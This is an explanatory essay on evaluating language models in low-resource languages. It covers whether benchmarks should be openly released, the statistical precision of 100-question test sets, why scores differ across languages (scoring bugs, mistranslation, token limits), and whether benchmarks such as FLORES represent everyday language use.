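The best argument for open release is that outsiders can find mistakes. It let Abdulmumin and colleagues correct the Hausa sentences in FLORES, and Ingimundarson and colleagues do the same kind of check on twelve Icelandic test sets. Te Hiku Media's own criticism of FLEURS also depended on open access to the Māori recordings. Duncan and colleagues do not release the benchmark they built to replace FLEURS, to protect the community's sovereignty, so readers have to trust their report that their speech recogniser beats OpenAI's on it.

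Open benchmarks are also more likely to get used. A company deciding which languages to test will probably choose those with a free, standard dataset and skip those whose dataset requires negotiating a licence. If developers already neglect a language, one more obstacle could mean that nobody tests it.

One argument for control is that equal permission doesn't produce equal benefit. Te Hiku Media points out that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open data. It argues that by releasing its data openly, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world". Tarkowski adds that large companies can combine open African data with their own and reach African customers before local developers have a product, which may leave them no market. Open licences are also irrevocable, so a community that regrets its decision can't undo it.

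Some supporters of open data objected that NOODL would close off a shared resource. They have a point about the name, since open licences usually don't discriminate between users. But without a restrictive licence, some data may not be released at all. Researchers and volunteers in Namibia created more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga with English translations. According to Rajab and colleagues, they couldn't release them because there was no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who had made them. A licence like NOODL might have made that data available to more people.

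*How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (Okorie and Marivate, 2024) describes this as a tension between the need for open, representative data and the community's agency. For benchmarks, how strong each side is depends a lot on what the items contain. A hundred invented questions about cooking are of little use as training data, so their writers lose little by publishing them, and the main reason for secrecy is to keep the test valid. Te Hiku Media's benchmark contains elders talking about their lives. Releasing those recordings would give strangers the elders' voices and stories, which would matter even if no developer trained on them.

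Builders can get many of the benefits of both open and restricted release by publishing a sample of the items and letting independent speakers inspect the rest under a signed agreement. Those speakers can then publish an error rate without publishing the questions. Te Hiku Media already does some of this, since other people working on Māori speech recognition contact it to share tools and benchmarks. But someone has to store the data, answer requests and run new models for years. Most communities with a small language lack the staff and government funding that Te Hiku Media has for its language technology.

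## How much can a hundred questions show?

Even if every question is sound and every answer is graded correctly, luck affects a benchmark score. A model that could answer 80% of all questions of a certain kind might get 75 or 86 right in a set of 100. This is random error, and its likely size depends mainly on the number of questions. Estimates of that size treat the questions as a random draw from a large supply of similar ones, so they can't account for uses of the language that nobody wrote questions about.

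### The range around one score

A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Here, the true value is the share of all similar questions that the model would get right. The usual textbook method is to take the score p on n questions and add and subtract

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 80 correct answers out of 100, the 95% interval is 72% to 88%, a margin of 7.8 points either way. This method assumes that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve, as the central limit theorem implies, but with 100 questions the approximation is rough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies. On those with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

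The method is least accurate for scores near 0% or 100%. In *Global PIQA*, the best model answered all 100 native-authored Kyrgyz questions correctly. The textbook margin of error for that score is zero, which would mean that the model could never get a similar question wrong.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and the two give nearly the same range here. The Wilson interval, with z = 1.96, is

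centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For 80 out of 100, the interval's centre is 0.819 ÷ 1.038 = 0.789 and its half-width is 0.081 ÷ 1.038 = 0.078, so it runs from 71% to 87%. For the perfect Kyrgyz score, the interval runs from 96% to 100%.

Correcting for guessing widens the range. On two-answer questions, a score of 80% suggests that the model can answer 60% of them without guessing, but the interval for that estimate is 42% to 73%, twice as wide as the interval for the score. With four answers, guessing succeeds less often, so the correction widens the range by only a third.

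The interval should also be wider if the questions come in groups, because a model that misses one question about a festival is more likely to miss another about the same festival. Suppose 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.2. The set is then equivalent to only 100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 56, independent questions, and the interval around 80% widens to about 68% to 88%. The Global PIQA organisers reduced this problem by filtering out similar questions, but they couldn't do so for sets with no questions to spare, such as the 100 that one person wrote in Ekpeye.

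### The best of many models

The best model scored 59% on the Burushaski questions in Global PIQA. The Wilson interval is 49% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The model may have known anywhere from none of the answers to about a third of them.

Even this interval is too optimistic, because it doesn't account for how the reported score was chosen. Each model's score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, so the model with the highest score is more likely to have been lucky. Its score therefore tends to overstate its ability, and this bias grows with the number of models of similar ability.

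On the 101 translated Ekpeye questions, guessing would score 25% on average. Six of the commercial models scored 18%, 20%, 24%, 28%, 32% and 33%, an average of 26%. If six models guessed independently, the best would typically score about 30%, so the top score of 33% is weak evidence that any of these models understands Ekpeye.

The effect grows with more models. If 146 models, the number in the current version, guessed independently on 100 two-answer questions, the best would score about 63% on average. The best Burushaski score is lower, at 59%, which suggests that models often make the same guesses and so count as far fewer than 146 independent tries. Correcting the 59% for guessing would imply that the best model knew 18% of the answers, which is probably too high.

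The bias is small when one model is clearly ahead of the rest, so it mostly affects the languages that models handle worst. One way to avoid it is to choose a model by its results in other languages and then report its score in the language being tested. Another is to pick the best model on half the questions and report its score on the other half, although that leaves only 50 questions to score it on.

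### Two models on the same questions

Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right and model B gets 88. Their Wilson intervals overlap a lot, but that overlap is a poor basis for comparing models that answered the same questions. An unusually hard question is probably hard for both models, so the luck of which questions were chosen partly cancels out.

A paired test uses this by looking only at the questions on which the models differ. Suppose both models get 76 questions right and 8 wrong. Of the other 16, only A gets 4 right and only B gets 12 right. If the models were equally good, each of those 16 questions would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 16 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 4 to 12:

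p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) ÷ 65,536 = 0.08

The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 heads, and the factor of 2 allows for either model being ahead. A p-value of 0.08 means that two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

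The result is close to the threshold for significance, so the choice of method matters. The textbook interval for paired differences puts B's advantage between 0.3 and 15.7 points, which would count as significant because it excludes zero. The exact test is somewhat conservative when there are few disagreements, but the textbook interval relies on the approximation that Bowyer and colleagues warn against for small sets. If one of A's four questions had gone to B instead, the exact p-value would have been 0.02, and it would be unwise to choose a model based on one question.

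Scores of 80 and 88 can also come from very different patterns of answers:

| Only A right | Only B right | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 20 | 0.22 |

Readers who see only the two totals can't tell which of these happened, so builders and testers should publish each model's answer to each question.

### How many questions are enough?

Sometimes pairing is impossible, for example when the two models answered different questions. To detect a difference between true accuracies p₁ and p₂ with separate sets of questions, each model needs about

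n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does (80% power). To distinguish a model that scores 80% from one that scores 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 questions per model.

The next table shows how slowly precision improves. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many questions.

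| Questions per model | 95% interval around a score of 80% | Smallest lead over 80% that 80% power can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 13 points |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 79% to 81% | 1.6 points |

Fewer questions are needed when both models answer the same ones. If only one of the two models is right on 10% of the questions, distinguishing 80% accuracy from 85% takes about 310 questions. That is still about three times as many as Global PIQA has in each language, and Chang and colleagues list the small sample as its first limitation.

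### Why the average is precise

The best model of October 2025 averaged 91.7% across the 116 language varieties in the first version of Global PIQA. That average rests on 11,600 questions, so its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.917 × 0.083 ÷ 11,600) = 0.005

or half a point either way. The model was lucky in some languages and unlucky in others, and most of the luck cancelled out. For a single language with the same score, the margin would be about 11 times as large, because 11 is roughly the square root of 116.

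A precise average is a poor guide to a model's performance in any one language. On the translated questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 68 points lower in Ekpeye than in English, but closing that gap would raise its average over 131 varieties by only about half a point.

Looking at every language separately doesn't solve the problem either. With 136 varieties, about seven of the 95% intervals should miss the true value by chance alone, and a reader can't tell which ones. The languages at the bottom of the list are more likely than others to have had bad luck, for the same reason that the top model is likely to have had good luck.

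The half-point margin also depends on the questions being different in each language. The translated part of Global PIQA has 131 versions of the same 103 questions. If those questions happen to suit a model, they will suit it in most languages, and averaging over 131 versions won't remove that luck.

### Noise during training

Developers often test a model repeatedly during training, using saved copies called checkpoints. Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* with small models trained mostly on English, plus a limited amount of text in another language. Their method, LINK, replaces some English words in the training text with dictionary translations to help the model connect the two languages.

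On the 100-question sets from Global PIQA, scores moved by up to 16 points between consecutive checkpoints in Igbo, 10 in Yoruba and 6 in Amharic, compared with 0.6 to 1.1 points on German benchmarks. The figures for the African languages are maximums, so this comparison exaggerates the usual gap. Sedova and colleagues describe the low-resource benchmarks as two to three times noisier overall.

The questions are the same at each checkpoint, so a 16-point change means the model changed at least 16 of its answers. This could easily happen if the model barely prefers one answer to the other. A model that guessed at random at each checkpoint would switch between right and wrong on about half the questions, and its score on 100 questions would typically move by 7 points, occasionally by 16. On 2,000 questions, the typical change would be 1.6 points.

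This noise can make it hard to tell whether a method works. The table shows the scores on the Yoruba questions at the last checkpoint. One version of LINK replaces words throughout the English text, and the other replaces them only in scientific text.

| Training text | Model with 345 million parameters | Model with 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba only | 53% | 47% |
| Yoruba and English | 47% | 55% |
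| With LINK throughout | 55% | 57% |
| With LINK in scientific text | 44% | 54% |

The Wilson intervals for all eight scores include 50%, so none of the models can be distinguished from random guessing, and the scores give little basis for comparing methods. The better evidence for LINK comes from its experiments in German, French and Chinese, which have much larger translated tests.

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints would give a steadier number, and so would training the same model several times, which takes more compute. But neither adds questions, so the error from having only 100 remains.

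### Choosing the most informative questions

Some questions tell us more about a model than others. A question that every model gets right can't help to rank them, and neither can one on which every model guesses. Item response theory, which exam designers developed for tests of people, gives a way to measure this. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

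P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When θ equals b, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. For multiple-choice questions, a third parameter c allows for guessing, and the probability becomes c + (1 − c) × P.

To estimate these values, researchers start with a table showing which models answered which questions correctly. They use a rough estimate of each model's ability, such as its total score, to find the a and b for each question that best fit the right and wrong answers. They then use those values to re-estimate the abilities, and repeat until the estimates barely change. A question that only strong models get right will have a high b. If weak models do as well on a question as strong ones, its a will be near zero.

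This can also reveal labelling mistakes. When a label is reversed, strong models are marked wrong more often than weak ones, and *a* comes out negative. Negative values of *a* could have revealed the two Global PIQA datasets with reversed labels without anyone translating the questions, provided that some models understood the language.

In the two-parameter form, a question's information about ability is a² × P(1 − P). The more information a test has in total, the smaller the error in the estimate of θ.

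| Question | a | Chance that the model gets it right | Information | Questions needed for a total of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched to the model and sharp | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 25 |
| Sharp but too easy | 2 | 98% | 0.07 | About 350 |
| Well matched but blunt | 0.5 | 50% | 0.06 | 400 |

Twenty-five well-chosen questions can be as informative as several hundred poorly chosen ones. Maia Polo and colleagues used this idea in *tinyBenchmarks* (2024). They fitted an item response model to several hundred language models' answers on existing English benchmarks, grouped questions with similar parameters, and picked one from each group. To estimate a new model's score, they tested it on the chosen questions and either weighted each one by the size of its group or used the fitted model to predict the remaining answers. On MMLU, 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions were enough to estimate the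 full score to within about two points on average. An estimate from 100 random questions would typically be off by three or four points.

The 100 questions gave accurate estimates because researchers chose them using several hundred models' answers to all 14,000, so an arbitrary 100 might not do as well. With answers from only ten models, the estimates would be poor. If eight of ten models get a question right, the share of similar models that would do so could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. With 146 models and the same success rate, the range would be 73% to 86%.

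The method also needs a larger pool of questions to choose from, which most low-resource languages don't have. It could work for Yoruba, which has about 1,400 questions, but not for Ekpeye. It couldn't rate the translated Ekpeye questions by difficulty either, since the models' answers to them look like guesses. Researchers could borrow difficulties from another language, but a question may not be equally hard in both, as with the question about melting and dissolving sugar.

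Item response theory could save annotators time, as Marivate suggests, when native speakers have to grade written answers. But they would first have to grade many models' answers to every question in the pool. For multiple-choice questions, it mostly saves computing, which is already cheap. Testing seven commercial models on Global PIQA cost Chang and colleagues about $314.

Dropping questions that don't separate models is also risky. A question about a local custom that every current model gets wrong would tend to be discarded, even though it may be the best evidence of what models don't know.

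### Small and careful, or large and machine-made?

A builder might machine-translate 10,000 questions to avoid the wide intervals that 100 questions give. Ingimundarson and colleagues accept that statistical power matters, but argue that builders too often put it ahead of precision. They cite considerable evidence that small, carefully curated sets often indicate performance as well as larger synthetic ones, or better.

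Whether they are right depends on the kind of error in the large set. In the earlier example, two models' scores fall from 90% and 80% to 77% and 69% when a fifth of the questions are broken. On 100 sound questions, the standard error of the gap between the models (the typical size of its random error) is 5 points if we ignore pairing. On 5,000 machine-made questions with those flaws, it is 0.9 points. The large set ranks the models far more reliably, because its 8-point gap is about nine times the standard error, while the 10-point gap on the small set is twice the standard error.

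A larger test set doesn't help if its flaws favour one model, as they may have done in Global MMLU's machine-translated Yoruba. If the worse model gains 12 points from such flaws, it will rank first on the large set, and adding more questions will only make the wrong result look more certain.

A large set can also be useless if its questions are too hard. Sedova and colleagues tested their models, which had 345 million or 1.3 billion parameters, on Global MMLU, and none scored above 28% in any of the eight languages. Guessing would give 25%, so they set these results aside and used easier tests.

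Size alone isn't worth much, but comparing good questions with bad ones gives less support for small sets than it seems to. Small sets are usually better curated because checking takes labour, and the benefit comes from the curation. The Icelandic version of WinoGrande is both careful and fairly large. Ingimundarson and colleagues found no severely flawed questions in their sample of it, and a score of 80% on its 1,088 questions has a margin of error of only about 2.4 points.

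If native speakers can't write a thousand good questions, a builder can use a large machine-translated set to rank the models and 100 native-written questions to check whether that ranking is badly biased. If a model leads by 10 points on the translated set but trails by 15 on the native-written one, random error is an unlikely explanation, and the builder should ask native speakers to read the translated questions that the model got right.

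## Does a lower score in one language mean the model is worse at it?

A lower score usually means the model is worse at the language, but the gap is a poor measure of how much worse, because mistranslated questions and scoring programs that misread numbers written in that language also lower scores.

### The measured gaps

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 15 tasks in 64 African languages. GPT-4o, the best model in the current version, averaged 59.6 out of 100. That average mixes different tasks for different languages, because 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five of the datasets. A smaller version, AfroBench-Lite, gives a cleaner comparison because it uses the same seven tasks in English and 14 African languages.

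*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) extended an existing set of 500 maths problems to 18 more languages, from Hindi to Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000 speakers. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the problems. Across 27 models, scores were 2.15 points lower on average in these languages than in four high-resource ones. The gap was 0.67 points in Greek and Polish and 4.86 in Chuvash and Amharic.

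*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) asked eight models the same 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. A language model graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness.

| Test | Models | English | Other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroBench-Lite | GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 (14 African languages) | 19.1 |
| AfroBench-Lite | Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 (14 African languages) | 37.1 |
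| *PluraMath* | GPT-5.4 | 16.2 (four high-resource languages) | 15.7 (18 languages) | 0.5 |
| Beibitkhan | All eight | 90.7 | 76.9 (Kazakh), 74.0 (Mongolian) | 13.8, 16.7 |
| Beibitkhan | Five trained mostly on English | 92.2 | 88.2 (Kazakh), 87.3 (Mongolian) | 4.0, 4.9 |

Aya Expanse accounts for more than half of the overall gaps in the Kazakh and Mongolian study. It scored 82.3 in English but only 15.7 in Kazakh, where it often answered in Kyrgyz, a related language, and 4.7 in Mongolian. Without it, the gaps are about 6 points for Kazakh and 8 for Mongolian. Cohere built Aya Expanse for 23 languages, which don't include Kazakh or Mongolian. Beibitkhan describes it as a model for more than 100 languages, but that was its predecessor, Aya-101.

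The gap also depends on the task. On AfroBench-Lite, GPT-4o scored 6 points lower in African languages than in English at naming the topic of a sentence, but 32 points lower at school maths. A model can guess that a sentence is about sport from one or two words it recognises, while solving a maths problem can require understanding a word like "each".

The older gaps have narrowed a lot in languages with plenty of text. When researchers introduced the maths test MGSM in 2022, Google's PaLM averaged 55% on it. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found that three leading models of 2025 scored at least 98% in all 11 languages of a corrected version, including Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. In the Kazakh and Mongolian study, the five models trained mostly on English, most of them from late 2025, lost only 4 or 5 points.

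The gap remains very large in languages with the least text, such as Ekpeye, where the best model does little better than guessing on Global PIQA's translated questions. For larger African languages, the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) gives AfroBench-Lite results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0. On average, both models did better in English than in African languages, and the gap was especially large when they had to translate into an African language. But Gemini 2.0 identified topics about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Both models date from early 2025, so current ones have probably closed more of the gap.

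### Six possible causes

A score gap between two languages can have several causes at once. To isolate one, a tester has to change one thing and keep the rest the same.

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The model breaks the answer format or runs out of space | Rescore the same answers by hand, and repeat the test with a higher length limit |
| Translation errors | Have native speakers correct the questions, then retest the same models |
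| Harder questions in one language | Have native speakers of each language answer them |
| The language of the prompt | Keep the question and change only the language of the instructions or the reasoning |
| Weaker command of the language | Ask questions that need no local knowledge in both languages |
| Missing local knowledge | Ask local questions in the local language and in English |

### Misread answers and mistranslated questions

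GPT-5 originally scored 97.6% on MGSM in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. Because Swahili has far less text online than French, Peter and colleagues suspected a problem with the test.

Part of the 17.6-point gap between GPT-5's English and French scores was due to the scoring program, which came from the data science site Kaggle and assumed English number formats. It deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, so it read the French answer "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. Fixing this raised the French score by 10 points. Correcting the questions added another 8.4, and the gap fell to 1.2 points, or three questions out of 250.

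Bengali had a similar problem. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2% at first, mainly because it often wrote its answers in Bengali digits. It scored 91.2% after the corrections.

Professional translators had produced the questions, but some translations were wrong. In one problem, every second glass costs 60% of the full price, but in the German version every additional glass costs 60%, which changes the answer. In another, a translator had turned Tuesday into Thursday, but most models worked out the intended meaning and still answered correctly, so a high score doesn't prove that a translation is accurate.

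The way Peter and colleagues found these errors probably makes the remaining gap look too small. If most of the strong models got a question wrong, they retranslated it, checked whether models could solve the new version, and repeated the process if not. This removes translation errors, but it can also remove questions that the models got wrong because they didn't understand the language well. The change to the scoring program doesn't have this weakness. OpenAI's small open model GPT OSS 20B still scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English. Native speakers could avoid this bias by checking every question without knowing which ones the models had missed.

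### Answers that run out of space

Testers often limit how many tokens a model may write, and the same limit allows much less text in some languages than in others. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares how many tokens different models' tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) produce for African languages and for English. With OpenAI's o200k tokenizer, Swahili takes 1.5 times as many tokens as English, Yoruba 1.9 times and Amharic 7.4 times. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, a model can therefore write only about as much in Amharic as it could in English with 270. With the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4, Amharic takes only 2.5 times as many tokens as English, so the same limit restricts some models more than others.

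*PluraMath* limited models' responses to about 2,000 tokens, which may be part of the reason Amharic was one of the two languages with the largest gap. The limit matters less, though, for a model that reasons in English about Amharic questions. Hämmerl and colleagues had people read some of the models' reasoning and found that, in every group of languages, models often failed to finish within the limit.

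Similar scores can also hide a gap between languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 6.3 in the high-resource languages and 6.1 in the others, but it gave its answer in the required format only about a quarter of the time. The scores are close mostly because it rarely gave a usable answer in any language, so they are weak evidence of nearly equal ability. Hämmerl and colleagues report the share of usable answers next to each score, which lets readers notice this.

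### English is not always first

Researchers often treat the English score as the best a model can do. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, tested that assumption with 40 short scenarios in 12 languages. In one scenario, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native-speaker linguists adapted the scenarios from English, and 40 native speakers of each language answered the same questions as the models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in six of the languages.

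| Language | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

English came sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. For Grok-3, it was one of five leading languages with no significant difference between them.

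The native speakers' scores are the most useful part of the design because they rule out the possibility that the questions were harder in some languages. Japanese speakers did better than any other group, while all three models did worst in Japanese. Comparing a model with native speakers is also more informative than comparing it with its own English score. DeepSeek-V3 scored 77% in Catalan and 75% in English, so a tester who compared only those two scores would find no problem with its Catalan, even though it was 17 points behind Catalan speakers.

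However, the test is narrow. All 40 scenarios have the same kind of sentence structure, the models had to answer in one word, and newer models have replaced all three. Moskvina and colleagues ran each scenario many times, but there are still only 40, so GPT-4o's 12-point lead in Spanish over English amounts to about five scenarios. The study is good evidence that models don't always score highest in English, but it gives no reason to think they would score higher in a language like Yoruba than in English, because the languages in which they did so all have much more text than Yoruba.

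English also came second or lower for each of the three strongest models on the corrected MGSM, but only by one question.

### The language of the prompt

If models reason better in English, a low score in Kazakh might come partly from having to work in Kazakh. Beibitkhan tested this by telling models to translate each question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back. The five models trained mostly on English scored about one point lower this way. Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, which have more Chinese and multilingual training data, gained 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian. With two models and 50 questions, gains of that size could be due to chance.

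Hämmerl and colleagues found that most models improved little when asked to reason in English or when given machine back-translations of the problems. Translation errors may have cancelled out some of the benefit. Still, neither study suggests that the language of the prompt explains much of the gap.

The content of the prompt can matter more. In a Yoruba problem from AfroBench, Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days and five don't grow. GPT-4o answered 30, without subtracting the five. When the prompt included eight solved examples, it gave the right answer, 25. Ojo and colleagues wrote several prompts for each task and reported the best result, so that an unlucky wording wouldn't lower a model's score. Testers comparing languages should try the same number of prompts in each, because picking the best result from more prompts inflates a score more.

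### Weak language or missing knowledge?

A translated benchmark has the same questions in every language, so if a model scores lower in Lingala than in Danish and the translations are sound, a weaker command of Lingala is a likely explanation. But the questions reflect the source culture, so the score shows little about whether the model knows how people in Kinshasa live.

Native-authored questions can test that knowledge, but, as with IndQA, a lower score in one language may only mean that the writers for that language set harder questions. Researchers can use such a benchmark to compare two models in Lingala fairly, but not to compare one model's Lingala with its Danish.

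The *Global PIQA* organisers therefore planned a benchmark with both kinds of question. The following example shows how this helps, using invented scores that are already corrected for guessing. Two models answer a set of general questions and a set of local questions written by native speakers. The models answer both sets in a low-resource language and in English, and native speakers of the low-resource language answer both sets in that language.

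| Test (invented scores) | Model A | Model B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, in English | 90% | 90% | Not tested |
| General questions, in the low-resource language | 60% | 88% | 95% |
| Local questions, in the low-resource language | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| Local questions, translated into English | 84% | 62% | Not tested |

Both models score 60% on the local questions in the original language, but for different reasons. Model A loses 30 points on general questions when they are asked in that language instead of English, and gains 24 on local questions when they are translated into English. It has learned the customs but handles the language poorly, so it probably needs more training text in the language. Model B handles the language almost as well as English but lacks knowledge of the customs, so it needs training text about local life, in any language.

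A tester who used only the local questions would think the two models were equally good, while Model B would seem ready for local users if the test had only the translated general questions. The tester also needs native speakers' scores for comparison. If they had scored 65% on the local questions, Model B's 60% would be close to the human level, and the tester should look for questions that are too hard or have wrong answers.

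Global PIQA could supply all four tests, but few of its language varieties have human scores, and its organisers intended the English translations of the native-authored questions to convey only the general meaning. Each test has about 100 questions, so only large differences like those in the example would be clear.

*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of comparison with about 80 models in 13 languages, including Nepali and Telugu but no African language apart from Arabic. The general questions came from Global MMLU. The local ones came mostly from regional exams, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. Native speakers kept only the questions that were well translated and about the local culture.

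They used an item response model to put both sets of questions on one scale of ability, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). On the general questions, every model did better in English, by 0.79 on average. A gap of that size would lower a 70% chance of a right answer in English to about 51% in the local language. The gap was 1.22 for Telugu and Nepali and 0.54 for Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French.

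The English advantage shrank or reversed on the local questions. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one gap from the other and found that the local language had a relative advantage, averaging about 0.75, in 98% of model-language combinations. They conclude that models often have local knowledge that is easier to reach in the local language, but that their weaker command of the language hides it. Even without the subtraction, the leading commercial models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most local questions better in the local language.

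This conclusion assumes that translation doesn't make a question harder. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, and the local ones from the local language into English. Suppose a model is 15 points worse in the local language on both kinds of question, and translation always lowers a score by 5 points. The measured gap would be 20 points on the general questions and only 10 on the local ones. The difference would look like a 10-point advantage for local knowledge in the local language, although there is none. Contamination could have the same effect, because a model is most likely to have seen an exam question in its original language.

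Translation could explain the whole result only if it lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.37 in each direction, or about 9 percentage points for a question that a model gets right half the time. That is a large drop for translations that native speakers had approved, so some of the advantage is probably real. To measure how much, bilingual writers could write half of each kind of question in English and half in the local language, then translate each half into the other language, so that any loss from translation would affect both languages equally.

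## Does a small expert-written set represent the language people use?

A benchmark can have plenty of sound questions and still give the wrong idea of how well a model will serve speakers, if the questions come from a small part of the language. Suppose that 30% of what people ask of a model in some language involves formal writing and 70% involves everyday conversation. The model gets 90% of the formal requests right and 60% of the conversational ones, so its success rate for these users is

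0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%

If the builder takes every question from formal writing, the model will score about 90%. With 100 questions, the 95% interval around that score is 83% to 94%, and with 10,000 it is 89.4% to 90.6%. Neither interval includes 69%. Adding questions reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce the error from using only formal writing unless some of the new questions come from conversation.

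### What counts as the language people use

Representativeness is how well a benchmark's items reflect the situations in which people use the language. Those situations differ in many ways, so a small set can easily miss some.

Language varies most obviously by region, and even builders who set out to cover regional differences can miss them. For *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), native or near-native speakers translated questions into several Arabic dialects, and a native speaker reviewed each translation. The paper reports that a later check found some of the Emirati questions still leaned towards Saudi words. Spelling varies too, especially in languages without a written standard.

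Formality matters most where people use one form of a language for official business and another at home. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) reviews twenty years of work that began with Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and schools. The researchers expected their tools to work on the spoken dialects after some adaptation, but the tools worked much less well than that. The paper describes the same risk in Hindi and Urdu, Norwegian, and any other language that varies a lot, because researchers tend to treat the prestigious form as the language itself.

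Older and younger people may speak differently, and many people switch between two languages within a sentence. People also want different things from a model, such as a letter, an explanation or a translation. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues audited 51 multilingual benchmarks in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) and sorted their contents into 15 kinds of task. The ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds, while the 160 low-resource languages typically had tests for one to three. In the languages with the least data, the most common tests were translation and sorting texts into categories, but a good translation score is weak evidence that a model can write a letter.

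If builders know how often people use each kind of language, they can correct an uneven test. Suppose the benchmark in the earlier example has 80 formal questions and 20 conversational ones. The model's raw score is 84%, but weighting each group by its share of real use brings it back to 69%. This costs precision, because 20 questions now carry 70% of the weight. The number of equally weighted questions that would be about as precise is

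1 ÷ (sum of the squared weights) = 1 ÷ (80 × 0.00375² + 20 × 0.035²) ≈ 39

If a benchmark has no conversational questions, reweighting its scores cannot make them represent conversation. For most low-resource languages, nobody seems to have measured how much people use conversation and other kinds of language.

### What FLORES is about

FLORES, the translation benchmark, takes its English sentences from a news site, a travel guide and a collection of children's books. In the Māori data, Duncan and colleagues found only four mentions of Māori people, all about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. The sentences mostly report events and biographies in formal language, unlike everyday Māori conversation.

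This is partly unavoidable when 200 languages share one text. FLORES has about 2,000 public sentences, so an equal split among the communities that speak these languages would have given each about ten. The builders could still have chosen subjects that more people talk about. Motor racing and tennis gave Taguchi and colleagues' readers particular trouble. The Japanese reader didn't know the term "co-driver", and the Jinghpaw reader knew of no accepted word for a "net point". All the readers had been to university, so many other speakers would probably struggle too.

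The level of formality can also be wrong for the subject. The Japanese translators used the polite style throughout, which people use when addressing someone, but Japanese newspapers and books normally use a neutral style. A translation system that wrote natural newspaper Japanese could therefore lose points for its verb endings.

These choices can affect which systems score well. They may partly explain why training a translation model on Jinghpaw stories lowered its FLORES score.

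FLORES is typical of benchmarks that cover many languages in that it is translated. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted every pairing of a dataset with a language and found that 56% were translations. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, found that 61% of benchmark papers from 2021 to 2024 used material in its original language. Both figures can be right because Wu and colleagues counted each paper once and left out machine translation datasets, while the other count includes a test translated into 100 languages 100 times. For a speaker of a small language, the 56% is probably the better guide, since translated tests are often the only ones available in that language.

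One alternative is to write the source text in languages other than English. The translation benchmark *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and Coria Meglioli, 2025) does this with whole paragraphs. They cover more subjects than comparable datasets and several levels of formality, and they are easier for non-experts to translate. But the source languages are among the 23 that half the world's population commonly uses, so the version in a small language will still be a translation. It can include informal conversation, but it is unlikely to be about the life of the people who speak that language.

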